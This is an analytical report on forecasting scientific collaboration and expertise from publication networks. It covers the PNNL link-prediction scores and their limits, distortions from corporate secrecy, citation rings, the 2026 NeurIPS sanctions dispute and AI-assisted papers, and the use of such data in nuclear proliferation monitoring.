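To score the system, the researchers take a link that appeared in the test years, hide one end of it, and have the system rank the true answer alongside 200 randomly chosen alternatives. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is 1 divided by the true answer's rank, averaged over all questions. If the true answers to three questions rank 1st, 4th and 50th, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.02)/3 = 0.42.

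A system that guessed at random would be equally likely to put the true answer in any of the 201 places, so its expected MRR would be

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/201) / 201 ≈ 5.88 / 201 ≈ 0.03

These are the study's headline scores:

| Type of link | AI | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Partnership | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Expertise | 0.53 | 0.22 |

All six are far above chance. Partnerships are probably the easiest to forecast because most scientists publish from the same institution as before.

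The scores were 30% to 80% higher than those of the best static models, which treat the training data as one network and ignore the order of events. More of this gain seems to come from using dates than from the transformer. On the nuclear data, RE-Net, an earlier model that uses dates but has no transformer, was among the best performers, alongside the new snapshot version.

Systems with similar MRRs can rank the true answer very differently. A system that always placed it fourth would score 0.25, while a system that put it first 24% of the time and guessed at random otherwise would score 0.26, with half of its true answers about 69th or lower. The share of true answers in the top ten helps tell such systems apart. When the system forecast which established scientists would work with newcomers in computational linguistics, its MRR was 0.34 and the true answer was in the top ten 72% of the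 time. For collaborations in Web of Science, the MRR was slightly higher, at 0.36, but only 45% of true answers reached the top ten.

### From 201 candidates to a whole field

Analysts don't start with a list of 201 names known to include the right one. If the true partner ranks fourth on such a list, three of the 200 alternatives, or 1.5%, have scored higher. If those alternatives are typical of the 48,500 authors in the machine-learning data, about 730 authors in the full list would score higher than the true partner. The system's actual MRR for machine-learning collaborations was only 0.18, equivalent to a rank between fifth and sixth. By the same calculation, about 1,100 authors would score higher.

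Even when a system ranks the true partner first among 200 random alternatives, it may rank many others higher in the full pool of 48,500 authors. Suppose it would place 240 of them, or 0.5%, above the true partner. The chance that none of those 240 is among the 200 alternatives is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, so the system would get a perfect score on more than a third of such questions.

Performance depends heavily on which candidates a test includes, as well as how many, as Horawalavithana and colleagues warned in the *EXPERT* benchmark. For Huang and Kim's earliest period, the best method based on shared co-authors scored 0.81 on one sample of pairs, where 0.5 is chance. On another sample, with equal numbers of true and false links, no such method scored above 0.54. A random alternative to Chen's true partner will usually be someone from a different subfield, whom almost any method could reject.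 *Dynamic Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning* (2026), a survey of this kind of model, adds that studies using the same public data often build the network, divide up time and run the test differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

Horawalavithana and colleagues propose that analysts use the forecasts to narrow down which important scientists in a given country may start collaborating on an important topic, not that they treat the forecasts as findings. A rank of 700 out of 48,500 rules out 98.5% of the names. If 5% of authors worked in the country of interest, and the high-scoring names were spread evenly across countries, about 35 would remain. Someone could read that list in an afternoon, though its value depends on the number of false alarms.

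### Links between countries

The predicted collaborators will not be spread evenly across countries, because researchers mostly work with people in their own country. In the Web of Science data, the system predicted domestic collaborations better than international ones, through which expertise would spread between countries. The computational linguistics data showed no consistent difference.

Links involving China were the hardest to forecast in the nuclear data, although China was by far the most frequent country, with 5,632 interactions against 1,080 for the United States. More data usually makes forecasting easier. This may be because many of the random alternatives to the true partner were also Chinese. A model can use signs of nationality in the network to rule out nearly all the alternatives to a German partner, but these signs help much less when the partner is Chinese. Confusion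 between scientists with the same name could also have contributed. The study did not test either explanation.

Results by country for computational linguistics are based on incomplete data. Papers with no usable location, labeled "Other", had 27,661 interactions, four times as many as the United States.

PNNL has built search tools for analysts as part of the same project, including one that tracks nuclear research over time in India, Pakistan, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The published country scores give little evidence of how well forecasts would work for North Korea or Iran, whose scientists were not among the most frequent in any of the four datasets.

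### Old partners and new ones

If two people write together every year, a forecast that they will do so again is probably right but rarely tells an analyst anything new. The *EXPERT* benchmark therefore separates repeated links, first links between known scientists, and links involving someone absent from the training data. *EXPERT* still recommends including repeated links in tests, because an analyst may need to know whether a group will stay together.

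| Links in the test years | Computational linguistics | Web of Science | Scopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 29% | 45% | 63% |
| First link between known nodes | 35% | 48% | 31% |
| At least one unknown node | 36% | 7% | 5% |

Some of the variation in scores comes from how often partnerships repeat. The system forecast partnerships with Microsoft Research with an MRR of 0.75 in computational linguistics, where 54% of those partnerships were new, but only 0.43 in machine learning, where 94% were new. It also did 50% to 75% better for prolific AI scientists than for others, so it was most accurate about people an analyst would probably already know. Scientists with high eigenvector centrality were also easier to forecast in the AI data, but not in the nuclear data.

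The system's best result for newcomers was a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.64 in machine learning, 78% above the best competing model, but this figure combines all three types of link. For collaborations between established scientists and newcomers, the MRR was 0.11, and the system ranked the true answer in its top ten 30% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. It therefore predicted whom a newcomer would work with better than chance, but much less accurately than the combined figure suggests.

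The study also left out the obvious alternative of counting how often two people have written together before. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. Given a paper's first author, each method ranked earlier authors in the data as possible co-authors, without a shortlist of 200. For a paper with four other authors, for example, the researchers checked how many of the method's top four names were right. Counting past joint papers got 28% right. An agent based on GPT-5 got 32%, and a ranking method that Claude Opus 4.7 designed over 12 hours got 34%.

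All the baseline methods had a success rate close to zero for people who had never written together. Stronger AI models might do better, but some of the information they would need is missing from publications. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, gives as examples doctoral students' developing interests, hiring, funding that brings a team together and conversations at conferences. The visits and phone calls that spread the laser Collins studied are another example.

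### Keywords as capabilities

Horawalavithana and colleagues call the topics in their data "capabilities". For AI there are 20 of them, which fall roughly into three groups:

| Group | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Techniques and models | reinforcement learning, transfer learning, clustering, genetic algorithm, language model, translation model |
| Tasks | machine translation, summarization, question-answer, dialog, sentiment, nlg (natural language generation) |
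| Concerns, qualities and broad themes | fair, ethic, transparent, explanation, interpretable, interpretability, causal, adversarial |

The list of capabilities includes "fairness" and "transparent", but fairness is a concern and "transparent" is a quality that authors claim for their method, rather than a technique a person could know how to use or a task they could build a system for. The list also includes "interpretable" and "interpretability" as separate capabilities, and omits computer vision, robotics and the training of large models on thousands of chips. The 51 nuclear keywords range from "centrifuge" and "enriched uranium" to "civil engineer" and "international community". The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences is one of the most frequent institutions in the Web of Science data, which suggests that some of the papers concern radiation in medicine.

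A forecast counts as correct in these data if the scientist published a paper matching a keyword. Such a paper is evidence that the scientist works on the subject, but someone can publish on reinforcement learning by proving a theorem, criticising other people's experiments or training a robot. None of these papers would show that the author's laboratory could build a frontier model. Publications reveal even less about the ability to build nuclear technology, because the steps that matter most to a weapons programme are the least likely to appear in a journal.

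The scores for keywords are also hard to interpret. There are not enough AI keywords for 200 different alternatives, so the other candidates must include scientists or institutions, unless the test repeats keywords. If the alternatives came at random from all the nodes in the machine-learning data, fewer than one test in ten would include a second keyword. A system that had learned only that the answer must be a keyword would then score about 0.98, which is the stream version's reported score for this task. This may be a coincidence, and the snapshot version scored only 0.54 in computational linguistics, where the same shortcut would work. But without more detail about the alternatives, the 0.98 can't count as evidence that the system learned how scientists' careers develop.

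The system could also score well by ranking keywords by popularity, without any information about individual scientists. Suppose 40% of expertise links go to the most popular keyword, 20% to the next, 10% to the third, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 17. Ranking the keywords in order of popularity for every scientist would give an MRR of 0.56. A fair test would report how much the system improves on that ranking.

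Scores also depend on whether the system predicts what a scientist will publish on or who will publish on a given topic. In Web of Science, it predicted a scientist's next keyword with an MRR of 0.89, yet the headline score for nuclear expertise is 0.22. The headline score may include predictions of who will publish on a topic, which have thousands of possible answers. An analyst looking for unknown experts would need this second kind of prediction. On computational linguistics, the system scored 0.34 at it, two to four times as much as the best competing model.

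Horawalavithana and colleagues point out that their system, trained on data from before 2019, correctly forecast that language models would be a popular topic in 2020. But it could only choose from a fixed list of keywords, so it could not predict a topic that nobody had named yet. Experts compiled the list partly by how often each keyword appeared in the papers, which ran to 2021, so "language model" may be on the list because of the boom that the system then forecast.

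Newer work relaxes some of these limits. *Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extract detailed concepts from papers at three computer science conferences, then forecasts which unconnected pairs will have a high impact once someone connects them. Its tests include concepts absent from the training data. *SCoR* (2026) separates three forecasts: whether two concepts will appear in the same paper, whether researchers will establish a scientific relation between them, and what type of relation it will be. Such relations are closer to the substance of research than keywords are, but these are still forecasts of what papers will contain.

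### Forecasting which topics will grow

Another approach ignores individuals and asks which topics are about to take off. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Their rule flags a topic that meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
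- Its annual number of papers grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It has between five and 300 papers a year.

They applied the rule to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which ones at least tripled their annual number of papers by 2025.

| | Tripled | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

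Of the 71 flagged topics, 27% tripled, compared with 13.5% of all 223 topics. The rule flagged 63% of the topics that tripled. It missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to count as new.

The rule is useful as a first filter, but this result probably overstates how well it predicts. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after looking at five famous cases, one of which, large language models, surged in the test years. Tripling was also easier than it sounds, because the conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. A topic could therefore triple by raising its share of papers by about a third.

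For 2026 to 2028, the rule flags reasoning, AI agents, world models and several other topics. Papers on reasoning rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, largely after OpenAI had demonstrated the capability with o1-preview in September 2024. The rule may still help a funding agency decide what to support, but for this topic it gave no early warning of what AI systems could do.

Ajith and colleagues set the harder test of forecasting how much the share of papers on each of 202 AI topics would rise or fall over a year. The best of their simple methods, which used the past citation records of authors working on each topic, explained 17% of the variation between topics. Extending each topic's recent trend in a straight line explained 15%.

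*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) uses biomedical papers to show that how successful a topic forecast looks depends on what counts as chance. Gracia's detector picked 20 topics for each of six past years, and 85 of the 120 picks at least tripled their annual number of papers within about three years and reached 100 a year. Random picks from all topics would have produced 1.8 such successes, 47 times fewer than the detector. A fairer comparison is with random picks from the pool of promising candidates that the detector selects first. Those would have produced 26.7 successes, so by this standard the detector is about three times better than chance.

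Gracia developed the detector knowing how those topics had turned out and has not published how it works, so the 85 successes are weak evidence that it works. Gracia proposes fixing the list, the pool of candidates and the rule for success in advance, and publishing a digital fingerprint to prove when the list existed. Gracia has now sealed six lists, with results due in 2029 and 2030. Gracia found no commercial provider or public programme that reports how its past lists of emerging topics turned out.

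## When publications stop reflecting the research

Forecasts and rankings based on publications depend on papers reflecting research in much the same way across years and countries. If every laboratory always published half its results, an analyst could still compare laboratories and follow trends. But companies now keep more of their methods secret, universities reward researchers for the same numbers that analysts count, political disputes affect where researchers publish, and AI systems write papers and produce some of the ideas in them. Any of these can change an indicator even when expertise stays the same.

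### Results that companies keep to themselves

The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most cited fell to six in 2024. These six are probably papers that companies wrote without outside partners. They can't include every paper with a company author, because Stanford HAI also credits Google with seven papers on the 2024 list and Microsoft with five. Part of the fall may therefore be due to company researchers writing more of their best-known papers with academics, rather than to growing secrecy.

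Developers' disclosures about their models are clearer evidence. In 2020, developers released the training code for about as many notable models as they withheld it for. In 2025, they withheld it for most models and made it open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while estimates of the computing power used in training have kept rising. Because the leading developers stopped reporting the size of their models, a chart of the published counts would wrongly suggest that models had stopped growing.

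Companies can also delay papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1-preview in less than six months, so an embargoed paper could appear after a competitor had caught up.

American companies still accounted for about a quarter of US AI papers in 2024, excluding papers with unknown affiliations. But a company has the most reason to withhold results that would help its competitors or that others could misuse, and these are often the results that matter most to an analyst.

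For example, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026 announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record, a security news site. Neither company would get credit for this work in a ranking of institutions by their papers on code-breaking, and the public knows about it only because they chose to announce it.

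A laboratory can publish less while doing more research. Suppose it finished 125 studies in 2021 and published 80% of them (100 papers), then finished 150 studies in 2025 and published 40% (60 papers). Its publications fell by 40%, although it finished 20% more studies.

Analysts can partly make up for secrecy with evidence that does not depend on a company's willingness to publish. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates training compute from a developer's hardware and how it was used, or by counting the arithmetic operations that training required. When it can do neither, it estimates compute from the model's test scores. Analysts can also search for researchers by name, as Sheehan and Zhuang did, to find out whether someone who no longer publishes still works in AI. A company's paper count is best treated as a minimum estimate of its research. A fall in the count is evidence of decline only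 if the company's staff, computing power or products have declined too.

### Rewards, fees and citation rings

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Many universities make publication counts a target. In China, promotions and performance reviews depend partly on how the China Computer Federation (CCF) grades the conferences where a researcher publishes.

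In 2026 the CCF lowered the IJCAI conference from grade A to grade B. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review of the conference by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. The site concludes that people may have overestimated the influence of the grades. The evidence for this is weak because the review gives no figure for earlier years, submissions to AI conferences have been growing quickly, and some researchers may have started their papers before the downgrade.

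A new fee at the same conference had a more visible effect. Submitting a paper was free if none of its authors had submitted another. If an author's name was on several papers, each one after the first cost $100, and the conference used the money to pay reviewers. The share of submissions whose authors had all submitted only one paper rose from 25% to 40%. No corresponding author had more than four papers accepted, while in earlier years it was not unusual for a leading researcher to have eight or more.

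If $100 can change submissions this much, a promotion or a large bonus could change them far more. The fee may have persuaded researchers to drop their weaker papers, as the organisers wanted. But authors could also avoid it by leaving a colleague's name off a paper, which would remove real collaborations from a co-authorship network. The published figures don't show how often either happened.

Counting accepted papers instead of submissions gives some protection against inflated numbers. China's acceptance rate at IJCAI was about 13%, compared with 33% for Austria, though Austria submitted far fewer papers. The conference accepted 541 Chinese papers, about 55% of the total if the subject breakdown in the review is right. Peer review therefore reduced China's share by at least five percentage points. A country can still raise its count by submitting more papers, because if a 13% acceptance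 rate holds, every 100 extra submissions add about 13 accepted papers.

Researchers can also pursue citations for their own sake, for example by forming a citation ring, in which they agree to cite one another's papers. Suppose ten researchers each write four papers a year, and each paper cites one paper by each of the other nine. Every member gains 36 citations a year, even if nobody outside the ring reads their work. In 2023 Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, left mathematics out of its annual list of highly cited researchers because it was concerned about such manipulation. Mathematicians cite relatively few papers, so a small group can have a large effect on the ranking.

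A null model can help find citation rings. If the ten researchers write 40 of the 10,000 papers in their field each year, and each paper has 30 references chosen at random from the field, the expected number of citations among them is 40 × 30 × 0.004 = 4.8 a year. The actual number is 360, or 75 times as many. But ten honest specialists in a narrow subject would also cite one another much more often than they would by chance. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated, but it is a reason to read the papers and check whether the references are relevant.

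An analyst who suspects a citation ring can recalculate the ranking without citations from inside the group. Similarly, if a country's universities reward papers in certain journals, the analyst can check whether its researchers have also gained on measures that nobody rewards, such as how often foreign laboratories use their code. A large gain on the rewarded measure alone suggests that the researchers' behaviour has changed more than their ability.

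### The 2026 NeurIPS dispute

Politics can change where researchers publish, and a clear recent case is the dispute over NeurIPS. On 23 March 2026 its organisers released a handbook saying they could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing organisations under US sanctions. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), this was the first time the conference had explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. The rule effectively banned the technology company Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, as The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported.

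The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). On 27 March CAST stopped accepting applications for funds to attend the conference. It said it would direct the money to conferences in China or to foreign ones that respected Chinese researchers' rights, Baptista reported for Reuters. Some researchers outside China objected too. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes a computer scientist in Singapore who refused to review papers for NeurIPS, although the rule did not affect her.

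NeurIPS reversed the policy the same day. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the handbook had linked to a government search tool covering many more restrictions than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and apologised.

The corrected rule still excludes some researchers. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars submissions from anyone on the US government's list of Specially Designated Nationals, and from anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with a person or organisation on it. Baptista notes that the US often uses this list against militants and drug traffickers. Tang describes the original rule as already based on this list, which he says includes about 873 Chinese entities, but NeurIPS and Baptista both describe the original as broader.

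The reversal did not end the boycott. In April, a Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided because his co-authors worked in several regions and had different priorities. But Chinese participation has not stopped. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited talk at the main venue in Sydney on 8 December. He will be the first person employed at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to do so, according to *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 网易.

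Even a partial boycott could change which country appears to lead. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers and an analyst assigns each one to the first author's country. The next year, a quarter of the Chinese papers go to other conferences.

| | Before the boycott | After the boycott |
|---|---|---|
| China | 400 (40%) | 300 (33%) |
| United States | 350 (35%) | 350 (39%) |
| Other countries | 250 (25%) | 250 (28%) |

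If researchers in China boycotted NeurIPS, the United States could overtake China in papers there even though researchers in both countries did the same work as before. China only passed the United States in NeurIPS papers in 2025, so the effect of a boycott could be mistaken for the reversal of a real trend.

Measures of collaboration could move in either direction. If 80 of the 400 Chinese papers have foreign co-authors who insist on submitting to NeurIPS, only papers without foreign co-authors will go elsewhere. The share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author rises from 20% to 27%, and the researchers who remain appear more international. If Chinese researchers instead persuade their foreign partners to publish elsewhere, the share falls.

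A rule based on affiliation also gives authors a reason to change which institutions they list. Someone with posts at a sanctioned company and a university might name only the university. The main handbook from NeurIPS (2026) limits this by requiring authors to keep their publications and current affiliations up to date. If they don't, the conference may reject their paper without review.

To avoid mistaking a boycott for a decline in research, analysts can follow people instead of a conference. For example, they could look for all the 2026 papers by everyone who published at NeurIPS in 2025, including preprints and papers at Chinese conferences. This only works if the database covers those conferences, which may matter more in future because CAST has been asking their organisers how they could become more competitive. Analysts can also compare NeurIPS with the Association for Computing Machinery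 (ACM), a New York-based society whose policy NeurIPS describes as consistent with its own corrected one. In 2025, 40% of ACM's 40,000 articles had a corresponding author in China. If the Chinese share falls at NeurIPS but not at ACM, researchers have probably changed venue.

Sanctions have threatened the publication record before. In 2004, the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. If the ruling had stood, those countries' research might have become less visible in American journals, even if the research itself had not changed.

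Attendance is an even less reliable measure than papers, because visas affect it. China had the most registrations at IJCAI in Germany, with 669, but a reporter from 雷峰网 saw far fewer Chinese participants there. A vice-chair of the programme committee attributed much of the gap to the German consulate in Guangzhou, which had refused many visa applications.

### Papers written with AI

NeurIPS ran an AI-text detector called Pangram on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Pangram divides each paper into stretches of text and flags those it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated writing. It flagged every stretch in 273 papers (28.2%). According to NeurIPS, this result means that the authors used AI substantially in many places, not that AI wrote the whole paper.

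This much AI use is surprising because the track's rules allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. In its June newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) explained that heavy use of AI could give reviewers more to verify and raise questions about attribution. The figure may overstate AI use in ordinary research papers, since position papers depend more on prose and less on experiments.

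AI tools also seem to increase the number of papers each person writes. Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers who appeared to use language models posted about a third more papers on arXiv. The increase was more than half on preprint servers for biology and social science. The tools may not have caused all of it, because researchers who adopt AI may have been about to publish more anyway. The study also found that polished, complex prose was no longer a good sign of quality in papers that AI had probably helped to write.

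If researchers in one country adopt these tools faster than those in another, comparisons of output become misleading. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 researchers who used to write two papers a year, and that using AI raises a person's output by a third. If 60% of researchers in A use it and 20% in B do, A now publishes 2,400 papers and B about 2,130. A appears to have 12.5% more research capacity, although both countries have the same number of researchers. Such differences are likely, since the study of PubMed Central papers found that AI-assisted writing was growing fastest among less established scientists in countries where English is not the main language.

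Some of these extra papers may be valuable. With AI, a researcher who used to spend months writing in a second language may now publish sound results that would otherwise have gone unpublished, which makes the publication record more complete. Someone else may use AI to turn one study into three papers, which makes the record less accurate. A paper count alone can't distinguish between these two uses.

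Selective conferences offer only limited protection. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter, and by 38% in the last year, according to KrASIA. More researchers and more AI use could both have contributed. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports an acceptance rate similar to that of previous years, so accepted papers have grown about as fast as submissions. Reviewers also miss some obvious problems. The Transmitter cites an analysis that found AI-invented references in many of the papers accepted in 2025.

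Counting active authors instead of papers would remove much of the distortion, because someone who publishes twice as much still counts once. Some distortion would remain, since AI also helps some people publish who otherwise would not have. Analysts can also track papers per author in each country. If this figure rises sharply after 2023, growth in the country's total number of papers is weaker evidence that it has gained experts.

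### Who has the expertise when AI has the ideas?

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their role was to verify, simplify and clarify the result, according to the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

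A bibliographic database will credit the paper to three people and their institutions, although the authors say the main ideas came from elsewhere.

Without the model, the three authors would probably not have found an algorithm that specialists had long failed to find. Another team with the same model might have found it, but someone would still have had to choose the problem and establish that the answer was correct. The paper is therefore good evidence that its authors understand graph algorithms well enough to check and improve a major result, but much weaker evidence that they could produce another one unaided.

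The paper is also evidence of OpenAI's capability, although the company is not on the author list. Anyone who can use the model has part of that capability, but they depend on OpenAI for access. A group that lost access would keep only what its members had learned from working with the model. An analyst should therefore treat model access like computing power, as part of a group's capability but not of its expertise. The agents in the paper by Li and colleagues depended on Claude in the same way.

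Aaronson says this use of AI has become standard. It also extends beyond mathematics. According to the announcement of Liu's NeurIPS talk in 网易, 300 AI agents worked together for two months on the later stages of training a model with about 400 billion parameters. If the people in charge published a paper about it, the author list would include a few supervisors and none of the agents. An analyst might conclude that a small team had the skills of a much larger one, or that the project had needed little work.

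AI-text detectors can't solve this problem, because they measure the style of the writing, not the origin of the ideas. If Khanna and his colleagues wrote their text themselves, a detector would find little or no AI text in their paper, even though its main ideas came from a model. A detector could also flag an entire paper whose author did all the research and used AI only to write it up.

To improve the data, databases could add a field where authors report which AI models they used and what each one did. Until then, analysts can collect such statements from the papers. These disclosures will be incomplete, since an author who wants credit for an idea has little reason to mention that a model proposed it. Interviews and tests of what a group can do without a particular model would be more informative, but they are practical only for a small number of groups. For everyone else, papers written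 before these models could do original research are better evidence of unaided skill than later ones, though they become less informative about current skill every year.

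## Use in assessing proliferation risk

Proliferation risk is the risk that a dangerous capability spreads to actors who lacked it. Nuclear monitoring analysts developed ways to assess this risk from publication records, and PNNL's forecasting system came out of that work. Nuclear weapons are also a useful test case because the history of several secret programmes is now public.

### Nuclear monitoring

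In *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment* (2012), Kas, Khadka and colleagues built networks of nuclear researchers from two decades of open theoretical and experimental papers. They used text mining to classify each paper by the weapons-related capability it showed, and did the same for authors, organisations, cities and countries. From this they identified the most active topics in weapons-related research and the key organisations and cities, estimated each country's expertise, and divided countries into established and emerging players. None of these results measures how often the method finds a weapons programme. A country with many civilian reactors will publish a lot on neutron physics, so it will tend to score highly whether or not it wants nuclear weapons.

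A later PNNL study, *Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), looked for influential people. It used 33,517 nuclear papers published from 2000 to 2019 to simulate how information might spread between co-authors. Its algorithm chooses a few starting people so that an idea reaches as many others as possible, a problem called influence maximisation. The authors with the most co-authors are not always the best choice, because their co-authors may overlap. Suppose each author passes an idea to each co-author with a probability of one-half. Two authors with 30 co-authors each will reach 30 people on average if they have no co-authors in common, but only 25 if they share 20.

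Chatterjee and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. The study may help identify who shapes open nuclear science. But the staff of a secret programme have good reason not to share what they know, so the most influential authors may be the wrong people to watch.

In *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution Using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information*, Glenski, Ayton and colleagues (2022) searched more widely, using 638 nuclear terms in English, Russian, Korean and Arabic across nine sources. The most frequent matches included "radiation" and "hydrodynamic", which also occur in medicine and engineering. Software grouped the results by topic, experts marked the irrelevant topics, and removing these cut the four largest collections by 41% to 78%. The researchers also discarded everything from bioRxiv, a biology preprint server. The map of expertise also depended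 on the source, with Scopus results concentrated in the United States and Google Scholar results in India and China.

Open papers are most valuable when better sources become scarce, as in the case of Iran. After the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement and Iran stopped complying with it, American officials were expected to learn less about Iran's nuclear programme, but Iranian scientists were still publishing.

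The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, has used similar tools for over a decade. Regine Schuler, an IAEA analyst, described them at a conference that Tabirian covered in *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation* (2015). The agency's software extracts authors, titles and affiliations from technical papers and finds clusters of links. Analysts use these to work out which countries are active, what type of material they use and whom they work with. They discard irrelevant clusters and study the rest themselves. Schuler said the technology should complement traditional analysis.

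### Tests against known weapons programmes

The political scientist Philip Baxter has come closest to testing the approach against history. In *Nuclear Communities* (2021), he tested whether the structure of a country's nuclear research community helps explain if the country acquired weapons and how long it took. He looked at the community's size, its cohesion, its division into separate compartments and its reliance on institutions to connect people. He found statistical evidence that structure matters, especially over-reliance on institutions. This is evidence that networks matter once a country has decided to build a bomb, but not that they can show which countries with nuclear scientists have made that decision.

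*Mapping the development of North Korea's domestic nuclear research networks* (Baxter, Hastings and colleagues, 2022) maps these networks using papers in North Korean journals from the start of the country's nuclear programme to 2018. The networks became denser over time, and different areas of nuclear research became more connected, particularly before milestones in the weapons programme. The researchers take this as a sign that North Korea got better at passing on knowledge. Hastings went further at a seminar in Singapore, arguing that network analysis could be "a clear indication of countries' nuclear-weapon capabilities", according to RSIS's *Seminar on Adopting a Network Analysis in Nuclear Proliferation Research* (2022).

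That claim is too strong for this evidence. The researchers already knew when North Korea had tested its bombs, so they could look for changes in the run-up to each date. Density, the share of possible links that exist, can also rise for ordinary reasons, such as longer author lists. If ten scientists write five papers in separate pairs, they have 5 of 45 possible links, or 11%. If they write two papers in separate groups of five, they have 20 links, or 44%. A comparison with North Korean research in agriculture or medicine would help, because a similar rise there would suggest that the pattern had little to do with weapons.

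Hastings, Lee and Kelley applied the method to the still-open question of whether North Korea could build the hydrogen bomb it claimed to have tested. *Assessing Intangible Technology Transfer in North Korea's Nuclear International Collaboration Networks* (Baxter, Hastings and colleagues, 2023) used several thousand articles to investigate how the country sought nuclear knowledge from abroad. Both studies examined a country that was already under suspicion.

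A proper test of early warning would rank every country with nuclear scientists using only papers published before, say, 1985, and then compare the ranking with weapons programmes that came to light later. The test would have to include countries with reactors but no weapons programme to measure the rate of false alarms. Even so, there are few past programmes to test against. If the method found eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from 44% to 97%.

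An analyst who finds a programme still doesn't know whether it will succeed. Hymans (2012) reports that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 definitively failed, even though nuclear hardware and knowledge had spread around the world. He blames rulers who undermined the professionalism of their scientists and technical workers. An analyst could learn from a paper count that those workers existed, but not how their government managed them.

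### Silence as a signal

A halt in publication can also reveal secret research. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how American physicists censored their own research into nuclear fission in 1940. Leo Szilard had tried to arrange this a year earlier, but a French team refused and published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. That paper helped to start official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within a few weeks the censorship was complete, and the government had played no part in it.

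The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) found that American journals had no new papers on nuclear physics and concluded, rightly, that there was a secret project, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. In April 1942 Flyorov wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own.

Flyorov's inference from the missing papers was correct, but it may have made little difference. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw his letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Spies had also told the Kremlin more than it could have inferred from missing papers. Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American work soon after the German invasion of June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*.

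The same reasoning could have misled an American watching for Soviet papers on fission. The Soviet Union suspended its nuclear research in 1941 because most of its physicists were doing other war work, so there would probably have been a gap in those papers even though the country had no bomb project at the time.

How much silence reveals depends on how likely it would be without a secret project. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a project at 10% beforehand, and a project would certainly stop publication. Bayes' rule then gives

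chance after silence = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × *s*)

where *s* is the chance of silence if there is no project.

| Situation | Chance of silence with no project (*s*) | Chance of a project, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists may have moved to other urgent work | 30% | 27% |
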